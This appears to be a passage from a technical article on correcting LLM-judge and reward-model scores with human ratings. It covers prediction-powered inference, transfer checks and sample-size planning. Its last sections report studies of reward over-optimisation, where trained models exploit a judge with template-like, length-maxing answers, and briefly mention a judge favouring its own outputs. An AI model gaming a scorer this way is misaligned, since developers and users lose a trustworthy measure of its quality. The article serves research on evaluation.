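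In another invented example, a reward model averages 1.42 on 10,000 responses and 1.30 on the 200 that people rated. People accepted 58% of those 200, and each extra point of reward went with a 12-percentage-point higher chance of acceptance. The estimate for all 10,000 is therefore 0.58 + 0.12 × (1.42 − 1.30), or 59.4%. The arbitrary constants in reward scores don't bias this estimate, but if they differ from prompt to prompt, they can weaken the correlation with human ratings and make the estimate less precise.

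Comparing two systems on the same prompts avoids this problem. Gao and colleagues apply the method with the gap between the two systems' human ratings as $Y$ and the gap between their automated scores as $f$. The share of human ratings saved is about the squared correlation between the two gaps. If the squared correlation is 0.4, an evaluator needs about 40% fewer ratings for the same precision. A reward model that is poor at scoring single responses across prompts may be much better at predicting the gap between two systems on the same prompt, so evaluators need to calculate the correlation for the comparison they intend to make. In tests on six machine-translation datasets, Gao and colleagues found that having both systems translate the same texts was generally more efficient than using different texts.

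An evaluator can also combine a reward score with a judge's score by fitting a regression that predicts the human rating from both. The evaluator then averages the predictions over all responses and corrects that average with the prediction errors in the reference sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version of this estimator, which can also include features of the response such as its length. With only a few hundred ratings, the regression should be simple. It is also safer to fit it on one part of the sample, measure its errors on the rest, and then swap the parts, because a regression fits its own training data too closely.

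As with panels of judges, a second automated score adds little if it largely repeats the first. Suppose the judge's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.6 and the reward scores at 0.5. If the two automated scores correlate with each other at 0.6, together they explain 39% of the variation in the human ratings, compared with 36% for the judge alone. The 200 ratings would then be worth 328 instead of 312. If the automated scores correlated with each other at only 0.2, they would explain 51% of the variation, and the 200 ratings would be worth 408.

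The relationship between scores and ratings may also be curved. Chen, Lu and colleagues simulated a judge that scored responses 1, 2 or 3. True quality averaged 1 for responses scored 1, 2 for those scored 2, and a value between 3 and 9 for those scored 3. All the corrections gave valid intervals, but regressions flexible enough to follow the curve gave the narrowest ones.

### Choosing between the corrections

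Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples when the reference sample is random and the judge is imperfect. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the weighted version of prediction-powered inference has the lowest variance any standard estimator can achieve with the same data. In simulations with 2,000 responses, its intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of the plain version. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the weighted version's.

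They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and a random 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 per pair, served as the reference sample. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average widths of the 90% intervals were:

- 27 to 30 points for the weighted version
- 35 to 44 points for plain prediction-powered inference
- 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen, which is almost the whole range from 0% to 100%

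This shows which correction works best, but not that the judges were worth using. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the weighted version's. The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, so they could add little information.

The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the share of acceptable responses differs between the reference sample and the set under evaluation. This can happen if evaluators reuse a sample built to study the judge's mistakes. Suppose 40% of responses are acceptable in the sample and 60% in the evaluation set, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both. In the sample, the judge accepts 54%, which is 14 points too many. Prediction-powered inference subtracts those 14 points from the judge's 66% pass rate on the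 evaluation set and gives 52%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the correct 60%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

Their claim depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets. These can differ if unacceptable responses are harder to spot in one set. For instance, if the evaluated model's bad answers are more polished, the judge's specificity might fall from 0.7 to 0.6. The judge's pass rate would then rise to 70%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction, still using 0.7, would give 66.7% instead of 60%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that features such as length may affect the judge, and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses. Reusing a correction for a new model is risky for the same reason, so it needs a separate check.

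The weighted version is therefore the better default when evaluators can draw a fresh random sample. The Rogan–Gladen correction suits a reference sample with a different mix of good and bad responses, provided the judge is accurate and evidence shows that its error rates are stable. If J is low, Fiedler advises treating all the corrected estimates with more caution, because switching methods often won't solve the problem.

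### How many human ratings to collect

Evaluators can also use these formulas before collecting any ratings. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats evaluation as two-stage sampling. In the first stage, the judge scores all $N$ responses. In the second, people rate some of them, each with a probability that the evaluator sets. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[g_i + \frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - g_i)\right]$$

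where $g_i$ is the human rating that the automated scores predict, $\pi_i$ is the probability of selecting response $i$ for human rating, and $\delta_i$ is 1 if people rated it and 0 if not. Dividing by the probability makes each rated response stand in for the others like it. If people rate 1 in 10 responses of some kind, each of their ratings counts ten times.

Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are correct. Here the evaluator sets the probabilities, so the estimate stays valid even if the judge is poor. When every response has the same chance of selection, the estimator is essentially prediction-powered inference. When the chances differ, the weights matter because an evaluator who mostly sends suspicious responses to people and takes an unweighted average of the ratings will make the model look worse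 than it is.

To plan a study, the evaluator first works out how many ratings would be enough without a judge, $n^*$. With equal selection chances, the number needed with a judge, $n$, satisfies

$$\frac{N}{n} = 1 + \frac{N/n^* - 1}{1-\rho^2}$$

In Kim's example, the goal is to match the precision of $n^* = 200$ human ratings, using a judge whose scores explain 70% of the variation in human ratings (ρ² = 0.7). This takes 65 human ratings if the judge scores 2,000 responses, and about 93 if it scores 400. However many responses the judge scores, the goal still requires at least $n^*(1-\rho^2)$ human ratings, which is 60 here. For a judge with a correlation of 0.6, the minimum is 128.

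Human ratings are most useful where the judge is least reliable. In one of Kim's examples, there are two groups of 500 responses, and the judge explains 80% of the variation in the first and 30% in the second. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes at least 94 ratings, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Equal sampling would need about 101, so the saving is small. In Kim's other scenarios, it ranged from about 2% to 12.9%. A bad allocation can require many more ratings. A design with 150 from the first group and 45 from the second needs 195 ratings to reach the same precision as the 94.

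The main risk is overestimating ρ² from a small pilot. If an evaluator plans for 0.7 and collects 65 ratings with 2,000 judged responses, but the true value is 0.4, the estimate will be as precise as one from 106 human ratings, not 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or checking a range of values. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides an R package for similar planning calculations.

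### Why a judge may not save more than half the labels

Better correction methods can't remove the need for human ratings. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human ratings required. They first show that no unbiased method can do better than weighted prediction-powered inference, so the gain is at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$, and then that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5 for such a judge.

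The result depends on several assumptions:

- Human ratings and judge verdicts are both accept-or-reject.
- The responses that people rate are a simple random sample.
- The method is unbiased and uses only the ratings and verdicts, not the content of the prompts.
- The judge agrees with people on at least half the responses, but its agreement rate is no higher than the share of the model's responses that people accept.

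Dorner and colleagues use the last assumption to express that the judge is no more capable than the model. Comparing their capabilities makes most sense when judging a response is about as hard as producing one.

This limit exists because good models rarely fail. Suppose people accept 90% of a model's responses, and the judge agrees with people on 90% of them. The judge then makes as many errors as there are unacceptable responses. If it wrongly rejects as many responses as it wrongly accepts, it identifies only half the failures, ρ² is 0.20, and 200 human ratings combined with the judge's scores are as precise as 249 human ratings alone. If it identifies every failure but also rejects an equal number of good responses, ρ² is 0.44 and the equivalent number is 360.

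As models improve, a judge must therefore be more accurate to save over half the labels. Once people accept 97% of responses, it must agree with them on more than 97%. A judge that makes a quarter as many errors as the model can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of eight. Dorner and colleagues also prove a similar factor-of-two limit for judges that give probabilities, though only for prediction-powered inference and with a modified measure of agreement.

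In experiments with models from 2024 or earlier, the best possible gain was usually below two, and often far below it. With accept-or-reject scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the gain reached two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. When GPT-4 judged conversations from MT-Bench, the gain approached two for some models but never reached it. These measurements may not apply to current models, but the proof doesn't depend on the model.

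Evaluators can avoid the limit by making judging easier than answering. A judge with a physician's checklist or a reference answer may be reliable even if it could not have written the response itself. Dorner and colleagues also mention specialised evaluators for tasks with plenty of training data. Sampling different kinds of response separately helps somewhat, but in their experiments it rarely gave more than a twofold gain over the same sampling without a judge.

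### What correction cannot repair

All these methods treat the human ratings as correct. If the raters judge something other than the target quality, the corrected estimate will reflect that instead. Suppose crowd workers accept 70% of a model's medical answers, but pharmacists would accept only 60%. A correction based on the crowd workers' ratings will tend towards 70%, and adding more of their ratings or more judge scores will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Raters' expectations of a product can bias the estimate in the same way.

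Random disagreement among raters is less harmful because it doesn't bias the average, but it limits a judge's correlation with the ratings and therefore how much the judge can reduce the number of ratings needed. If single human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the squared correlation ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so even a perfect judge can at most halve that number. Kim notes that the two-stage design does not address unreliable raters, and that the reliability of human ratings is uncertain in many clinical evaluations.

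If the available raters are systematically wrong, evaluators need a small random sample of ratings from people who can assess the target quality, and can treat the larger set of ratings as another imperfect signal. In the medical example, pharmacists would rate a few hundred answers. Crowd workers' ratings of thousands more would replace the judge's scores in the formula, or be used alongside them in a regression. Dorner and colleagues' limit applies here too. If crowd workers agree with pharmacists no more often than pharmacists accept the model's answers, their ratings can't cut the pharmacists' work by more than half.

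## Whether a correction still holds for a new model

Developers would like to learn a correction on one model's responses and reuse it for the next model, so that they need fewer human ratings. This works only if a given score implies the same quality whichever model wrote the response. That can stop being true when a new model writes in a different style. If its answers are longer and better organised, an LLM judge may raise its scores by more than the answers have improved.

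The table shows how this could happen, with invented numbers.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that the judge scores high | 50% | 80% |
| High-scoring responses that people accept | 80% | 65% |
| Low-scoring responses that people accept | 40% | 30% |
| All responses that people accept | 60% | 58% |

For both models, people accept high-scoring responses about twice as often as low-scoring ones, so the judge would look useful in a test on either. But the new model is slightly worse than the old one, despite its higher scores. A correction learned on the old model predicts that people will accept 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72% of the new model's responses, when they accept only 58%.

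### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are markers they measure in place of an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. Surrogates make trials cheaper and shorter, but a treatment's effect on the surrogate must reliably predict its effect on the outcome (Fleming and DeMets, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, 1996). Blood pressure meets this standard because earlier trials established that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes, so trials of new blood-pressure drugs need only show that the drugs lower it (Ellenberg, *Surrogate endpoints*, 1993).

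Irregular heartbeats did not meet this requirement. People who have them after a heart attack are more likely to die of cardiac causes, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave one of these drugs to 755 patients and a placebo to 743. The investigators stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that patients on the drugs had 3.6 times the risk of death from arrhythmia and 2.5 times the risk of death from any cause.

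Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves a marker that goes with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out:

1. Patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
2. The treatment does not worsen the surrogate.
3. Among patients with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment do at least as well as those who did not.

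In model evaluation, the treatment is replacing the old model with the new one, the surrogate is the judge's score, and the outcome is the human rating. The invented example meets the first two conditions but not the third, because at each score level people accept the new model's responses less often than the old model's. Checking that scores correlate with ratings tests only the first condition.

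Judge scores are in one way riskier surrogates than blood pressure. Lowering blood pressure acts on the patient's body, whereas raising a judge's score does nothing for the user. The score and the human rating are related only because both depend on the response. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three warning signs that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed. One of them, an association between surrogate and outcome that comes from a common cause, always applies to LLM judges.

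### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose checking each new model instead of assuming that a correction carries over. Their method compares cheap judge scores with expensive reference labels, which would normally be human ratings. It has six steps:

1. Collect reference labels for a random 5% to 25% of a base model's responses.
2. Fit a monotone map from judge score to reference label, meaning one that never falls as the score rises.
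3. Add response length to the prediction, since judges may favour long answers.
4. Have the new model answer the same prompts, score its responses with the judge, convert the scores with the map and average the results.
5. Collect reference labels for about 50 to 200 of the new model's responses, and test whether the average residual (the actual label minus the predicted one) is zero.
6. If it is not, refit the map with labels from the new model, or stop reporting an absolute level for it.

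The second step uses isotonic regression, which averages neighbouring values that are out of order. Suppose responses with scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 have average labels of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The middle two are out of order, so the fit gives both 0.45, and the overall average stays at 0.5. To include length, the method first fits a smooth curve that predicts the label from score and length together, then applies isotonic regression to that prediction. Two responses with the same score can then have different predicted labels if one is much longer.

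The fifth step is a transfer check, a test of whether a correction learned on one model's responses still holds for another's. If $Y$ is the reference label, $S$ the judge's score, $X$ the response length and $f$ the fitted map, then for the new model

$$E[Y] - E[f(S,X)] = E[Y - f(S,X)]$$

The average residual is therefore exactly the error in the corrected estimate. In the invented example it is 0.58 − 0.72, or −0.14.

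### The test on five systems

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four systems were a copy that differed only in its random seed, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, the 70B model with a different system prompt, and the 70B model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference labels on a scale from 0 to 1.

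| | Raw scores | Monotone map | Map with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems in the correct order | 90.9% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Typical error in a system's average | 0.083 | 0.022 | 0.026 |

These figures are averages over many sample sizes and shares of labelled responses, and the errors exclude the unhelpful system. The correction made the estimated levels much more accurate but improved the ranking only modestly. Five systems make ten pairs, so the gain of 3.5 percentage points is about a third of one pair. Four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful system, which should be easy to place. Adding length improved the ranking but made the levels slightly less accurate.

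The confidence intervals changed most. Nominal 95% intervals around the raw averages never contained the true value, because they were narrow and centred in the wrong place. Intervals that used the fitted map but treated it as exact contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Coverage rose to about 95% when the researchers refitted the map on 2,000 resampled datasets and added back the average error on labelled responses, much as prediction-powered inference does. These coverage figures also leave out the unhelpful system.

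The copy, the larger model and the model with a different prompt all passed the transfer check. The unhelpful system failed with an average residual of −0.31, which means the corrected scores overstated its quality by an average of 31 points on a 100-point scale. It still ranked last because its actual quality was more than 31 points below that of the other systems.

The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment doesn't establish that the corrected scores match human ratings. The judge and the reference model are both from OpenAI and used the same scoring prompt. If both overrate confident answers, the map will preserve that bias and the residuals won't reveal it. The experiment still supports the statistical method, which would work the same way with human labels.

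A smaller test took its labels from unit tests instead of a language model. GPT-4o-mini predicted whether programs would pass, and the researchers fitted the map on programs by GPT-4o. The correction held for GPT-4o with two other prompts, but failed for a deliberately buggy system (−0.28) and for programs that GPT-4o-mini had written (−0.065). Landesberg and Narayan attribute the second failure to the judge favouring its own work. GPT-4o-mini could also have missed mistakes for the same reason that it made them, and a test with one judge can't separate these explanations. Either explanation is a reason to run a transfer check before letting a model judge its own work.

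### How large a shift the check can detect

A system with instructions to mislead users is an easy test, because anyone who read a few of its answers would notice. Evaluators more often need to detect a shift of a few points between two competent models. Whether they can depends on the standard error of the average residual:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the residuals and $n$ is the number of labels from the new model. With 50 labels and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.042, and a test at the 5% level detects a shift only if the average residual is beyond ±0.083. A true shift of −0.31 is more than seven standard errors from zero, so the check will almost certainly find it. A shift of −0.05 is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, so the check will miss it 78% of the time.

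The next table gives the approximate chance of detecting a shift, again with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| True shift | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 10% | 16% | 32% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 38% | 65% | 96% |
| 0.10 | 65% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.31 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

An 80% chance of detecting a shift δ requires about $7.85\,s^2/\delta^2$ labels, or about 280 for a shift of 0.05. Accept-or-reject ratings from people usually vary more than GPT-5's graded scores. If their standard deviation were 0.45, the same check would need about 640 labels.

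In the code experiment, about 81% of GPT-4o-mini's programs passed their tests, so the residuals probably had a standard deviation near 0.39. A check with 50 labels would then have detected the shift of −0.065 only about one time in five.

Testing several models at once makes small shifts even harder to detect. Landesberg and Narayan tested four systems, so they used a stricter significance level to lower the risk of rejecting a sound correction. The stricter level also makes an unsound correction more likely to pass. With 50 labels, it reduces the chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 from 22% to about 9%.

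A pass is therefore weak evidence when the sample is small. A safer rule is an equivalence test, in which the evaluator reuses the correction only if the whole confidence interval for the average residual lies within a tolerance set in advance. With a tolerance of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a correction with no true shift needs about 380 labels for an 80% chance of passing.

This also limits how many human ratings a transfer check can save. Even if 50 labels give an average residual of exactly zero, the new model's level is still uncertain by ±8.3 points. Prediction-powered inference with the same 50 labels has about the same margin, and it corrects any shift instead of only testing for one. Reporting a narrower interval after a passed check is justified only if there are other reasons to expect a small shift, such as earlier checks on similar models.

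The average residual can also be zero because errors cancel out. A correction might overrate a model's medical answers by 10 points and underrate an equal number of its coding answers by 10. Landesberg and Narayan therefore call the check necessary but not sufficient, and suggest also testing residuals within ranges of the judge's score. Testing each range requires many more labels, since 200 labels split into ten ranges leave 20 in each, with a standard error of 0.067. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) notes that judge bias varies with features such as length and model family, and replaces a single overall correction with one designed to hold within many groups at once.

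### Ranking claims and level claims

A level claim gives a model's quality on an absolute scale, for example that people would accept 72% of its responses. It holds only if the average residual is close to zero. A ranking claim is only that one model is better than another. It can still hold when residuals are large, if both models have similar residuals or if the gap between the models is larger than the difference in residuals. The unhelpful system met the second condition. But if two models are 2 points apart, a 5-point shift in one can reverse their order.

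Landesberg and Narayan say that evaluators can postpone the check when they need only a ranking or are exploring informally, but recommend it when models are close or the decision is important. Their caution is justified because reusing a correction can produce a wrong ranking that looks certain. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions, using one Rogan–Gladen correction for both models. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, so the same error rates did not fit both models.

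In biology, Youden's J clearly differed between the models, which could have warned against sharing a correction. In mathematics, J did not differ detectably and the models' true accuracy was almost equal (a gap of 0.3 points), yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, with intervals that again excluded zero. Similar values of J therefore don't show that a correction is safe to share. Separate corrections for each model avoided these confident errors in mathematics. In biology, the weighted version of prediction-powered inference ranked the models correctly but overstated Gemma's lead so much that most of its intervals excluded the true value.

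Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a strictly increasing correction does not change how well a judge separates correct from incorrect responses. Ordering responses well is therefore no evidence that the corrected score levels are right.

A monotone map can change the order of models' average scores, even though it preserves the order of individual scores. Suppose model A's two responses both score 50 and model B's score 20 and 90, so B has the higher average. If the map converts 20, 50 and 90 to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, A's corrected average is 0.70 and B's is 0.45. An error in the map can therefore affect the models' ranking as well as their corrected averages.

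### When the new model is simply better

Like prediction-powered inference, the map can fail even if the judge has the same error rates on both models, because it depends on how good the base model's responses were. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, scores an old model with a true acceptance rate of 40% and a new model with a rate of 60%. People accept 67% of the old model's responses that the judge passes and 9% of those it rejects. The judge passes 66% of the new model's responses, so the map predicts an acceptance rate of 0.66 × 67% + 0.34 × 9%, or about 47%. The map ranks the models correctly but estimates a gain of 7 points instead of 20.

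Landesberg and Narayan found the same effect in real preference data. People preferred the first response in about 51% of the test pairs. When they fitted the map on data where that share was 30%, its estimate was 14 points too low, and when the share was 70%, it was 14 points too high. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed within a point of the truth on average. When the shares matched, though, its typical error was 3.2 points, compared with 0.9 for the map.

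A much better model may also get scores above any in the labelled sample. Isotonic regression is flat beyond the range of labelled scores, so it predicts the same label for all responses that score above it. Landesberg and Narayan suggest reporting only rankings if more than 5% of a model's scores are outside the range and the fitted curve is flat at its ends.

### Labels from the new setting

No method can guarantee a repair without new labels. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two settings that have identical responses and scores, where 25% of the responses are correct in one setting and 75% in the other. Any method that uses only the responses and scores must give the same answer for both, so it is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

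Their experiments mostly moved corrections between tasks, such as from mathematics to summarisation, rather than between models. A correction fitted on another task made the judge's probabilities less accurate in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for one fitted on only 16 labels from the new task. Part of that difference arose because the first correction adjusted two parameters and the second only one. When both adjusted one parameter, the figures were 13% and 9%.

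The more capable judges in the study gave more accurate probabilities before any correction, so a correction borrowed from another task could reduce their accuracy more. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a two-parameter correction from another task made the probabilities worse on average, while the same type of correction fitted on 16 new labels improved them. This result comes from one judge and small samples, but it suggests that leaving the probabilities uncorrected can be better than using a borrowed correction.

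Afrin and Shihab also built a formal test that rejects a borrowed correction only when its error provably exceeds a tolerance. In simulations with 1,024 labels, the test detected 13% of the corrections whose error exceeded the tolerance. They recommend using a small set of labels to make a new correction instead, and using the test only when labels are plentiful and a formal guarantee is essential.

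A transfer check applies only to the model and judge tested. The evaluator needs to repeat it if either is updated or the model is trained further, especially if the model is being trained to raise the score.

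## What happens to a score that a model is trained on

Corrections and transfer checks work best when a scorer's errors have little to do with how the developer made the model. Using a reward model or an LLM judge to choose which responses a language model learns from links the two, because the language model learns to produce whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake. Evaluators therefore separate the training evaluator, the scorer used in training, from a held-out evaluator, which training never uses. Over-optimisation means training so far against an imperfect score that the score keeps rising while target quality falls.

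### Why selection favours errors

The effect already appears in best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. In an invented example, the quality of responses has a variance of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.5. On ordinary responses, the scores are unbiased and correlate well with quality (0.82). But the best-scoring response of 16 scores 2.16 above average, while its quality is only 1.44 above average. The other 0.72 is error, because responses whose errors raise their scores are more likely to be picked.

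Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If X is quality, Z is an independent error with an average of 0, and both have normal distributions, then the expected quality of a response with score s is

$$E[X \mid s] = E[X] + (s - E[X])\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

In the example, the fraction is 1/1.5, so two thirds of any gain in score is a gain in quality. With 1,000 responses per prompt instead of 16, the winner's score is 3.97 above average and its quality is 2.65 above average. The overstatement grows from 0.72 to 1.32, so a bias measured before selection doesn't show how large the bias will be afterwards. The score also becomes less informative. Among the winners from groups of 16, its correlation with quality is only 0.61.

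Quality still rises with the score in this example, but more slowly. Quality can fall only if the relation between score and quality changes as the language model moves away from the responses that the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better, and a language model trained on its scores keeps adding text after the extra text has stopped helping. They had seen this in other experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

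### The rise and fall of the reference reward

Researchers had often observed over-optimisation before 2022 but had rarely measured it, because tracking it takes many human ratings. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the "true" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the large reward model's score.

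They measured how far optimisation had gone by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, K, between the original and the optimised model. It is 0 when both models give every response the same probability, and for best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing d for √K, they found that the reference reward followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning, in which the model's parameters change to make high-scoring responses more likely:

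$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain disappears at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. On the second curve, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The researchers chose the first formula using data on up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

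With larger reward models and more training pairs, the reference reward peaked higher and declined more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the reward models hardly did better than chance. A common precaution is to penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point, and this had about the same effect on the reference reward as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

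These results come from GPT-3-era models, but the basic pattern has held up. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in training methods with no separate reward model. The main weakness is that the reference was itself a model. All the reward models shared one architecture, and the large one was trained on flawed human choices, so the experiment could only measure how far the small models departed from the large one. Any answer the large model wrongly scored highly counted as good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup misses this second source of over-optimisation, and that correlations between reward models might keep the results from applying in real settings.

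### Two judges on medical and science questions

LLM judges with written criteria now often replace the reward model in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a judge has the same problem. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical prompts, which had about 30 criteria each on average. GPT-4o-mini marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met. For each prompt, the training method, GRPO, sampled 16 responses and made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

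Every 20 training steps, the researchers had the current model answer the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench that shares no prompts with the training data. GPT-4o-mini, the training evaluator, scored the answers against physician-written criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much and was not used in training, scored the same answers against the same criteria.

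For the 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. The held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. By then the model was receiving about 98% of the available reward on the training prompts, so the decline did not show up in the training score.

The researchers repeated the experiment on science questions, evaluating the model on 368 prompts from the ResearchQA benchmark. The held-out score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. At that point, GPT-4o-mini accepted 89.5% of the criteria, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 46.0%. Late in training, the model's science answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

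The decline on medical questions is much less certain than the decline on science questions, which was more than 20 points and far too large for luck to explain. The 8-billion-parameter model's medical score averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, 3 points below its peak. But that peak is the highest of 30 measurements, so it probably includes some luck, and later scores would tend to be lower even if quality had stayed level. The smaller models' medical scores also fell, by 4.7 and 3.5 points, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

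### Could the held-out judge be the one that changed?

Yang and colleagues argue that the curves diverge because the model is exploiting the training judge, not because the held-out judge is biased. A judge that is always 10 points too harsh lowers the whole curve by 10 points, which can't turn a rise into a fall. A judge with fixed error rates can't do this either, provided its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. By the pass-rate formula given earlier, such a judge accepts fewer responses only if fewer are acceptable.

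It doesn't cover a held-out judge whose errors change as the model changes, as the researchers concede. Such changes are plausible. Sunkavalli's essay study found judges that were harsher on better essays, and a judge that penalizes repeated headings more than readers do would become harsher as the model used more of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the judge starts with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 for individual criteria, that the scores are simple pass rates, and that true quality never falls. To produce the medical decline from 31.2% to 28.2%, the judge's sensitivity would have to drop to 0.79, which seems possible for a judge facing an unfamiliar style. To produce the science decline from 67.5% to 46%, it would have to drop to 0.60, which would mean that a strong model had begun to reject 40% of the criteria that the answers actually met.

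The researchers offer two further pieces of evidence. The first is that the two judges disagree almost entirely in one direction. On the science questions at step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted a criterion that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected in 43.4% of all verdicts, and the reverse happened in only 0.1%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because two judges that differ only in leniency also disagree mostly in one direction. The second is that the outputs collapsed into templates. This is better evidence because it doesn't rely on either judge. A reader can see that an answer consists of placeholder lists and runs on until the length limit cuts it off.

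No one rated the responses by hand, and ratings at a few checkpoints would help to show whether the answers got worse, as the held-out judge's scores suggest. Physicians could rate answers to the same prompts from steps 240 and 600, in random order and without knowing which step each answer came from. If their ratings fell as much as the held-out judge's, the decline would be real. If their ratings stayed level, the held-out judge would have been harsher on the later answers. If their ratings fell further, the two judges would have some errors in common, and the held-out curve would understate the decline.

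The number of prompts physicians need to rate depends on the size of the decline. If the change in human score between the two checkpoints had a standard deviation of 25 points across prompts (an assumed figure), an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point fall would require about 550 prompts, each rated at both checkpoints. A 21-point fall would require about a dozen. Prediction-powered inference, which also uses the judge's scores, would reduce the 550 to about 350 if the changes in the judge's and physicians' scores had a correlation of 0.6 across prompts.

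### What dropping criteria achieved

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues drop a random share of a prompt's criteria at each training step, keeping at least three, and score all 16 responses on the ones that remain. They still use all the criteria for evaluation.

The researchers suggest that randomly dropping criteria gives the model a steadier signal when a response is better on many criteria than when it wins on just one. They present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. In an invented example, one response beats its group by meeting a criterion with a weight of 4, and another by meeting four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both responses keep an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first lead and 1 for the second.

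The table gives the held-out judge's scores. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Prompts and model size | Peak, no dropping | Later average, no dropping | Later average, about 30% dropped | Later average, about 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
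| Science, 8B | 67.5% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4B | 63.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

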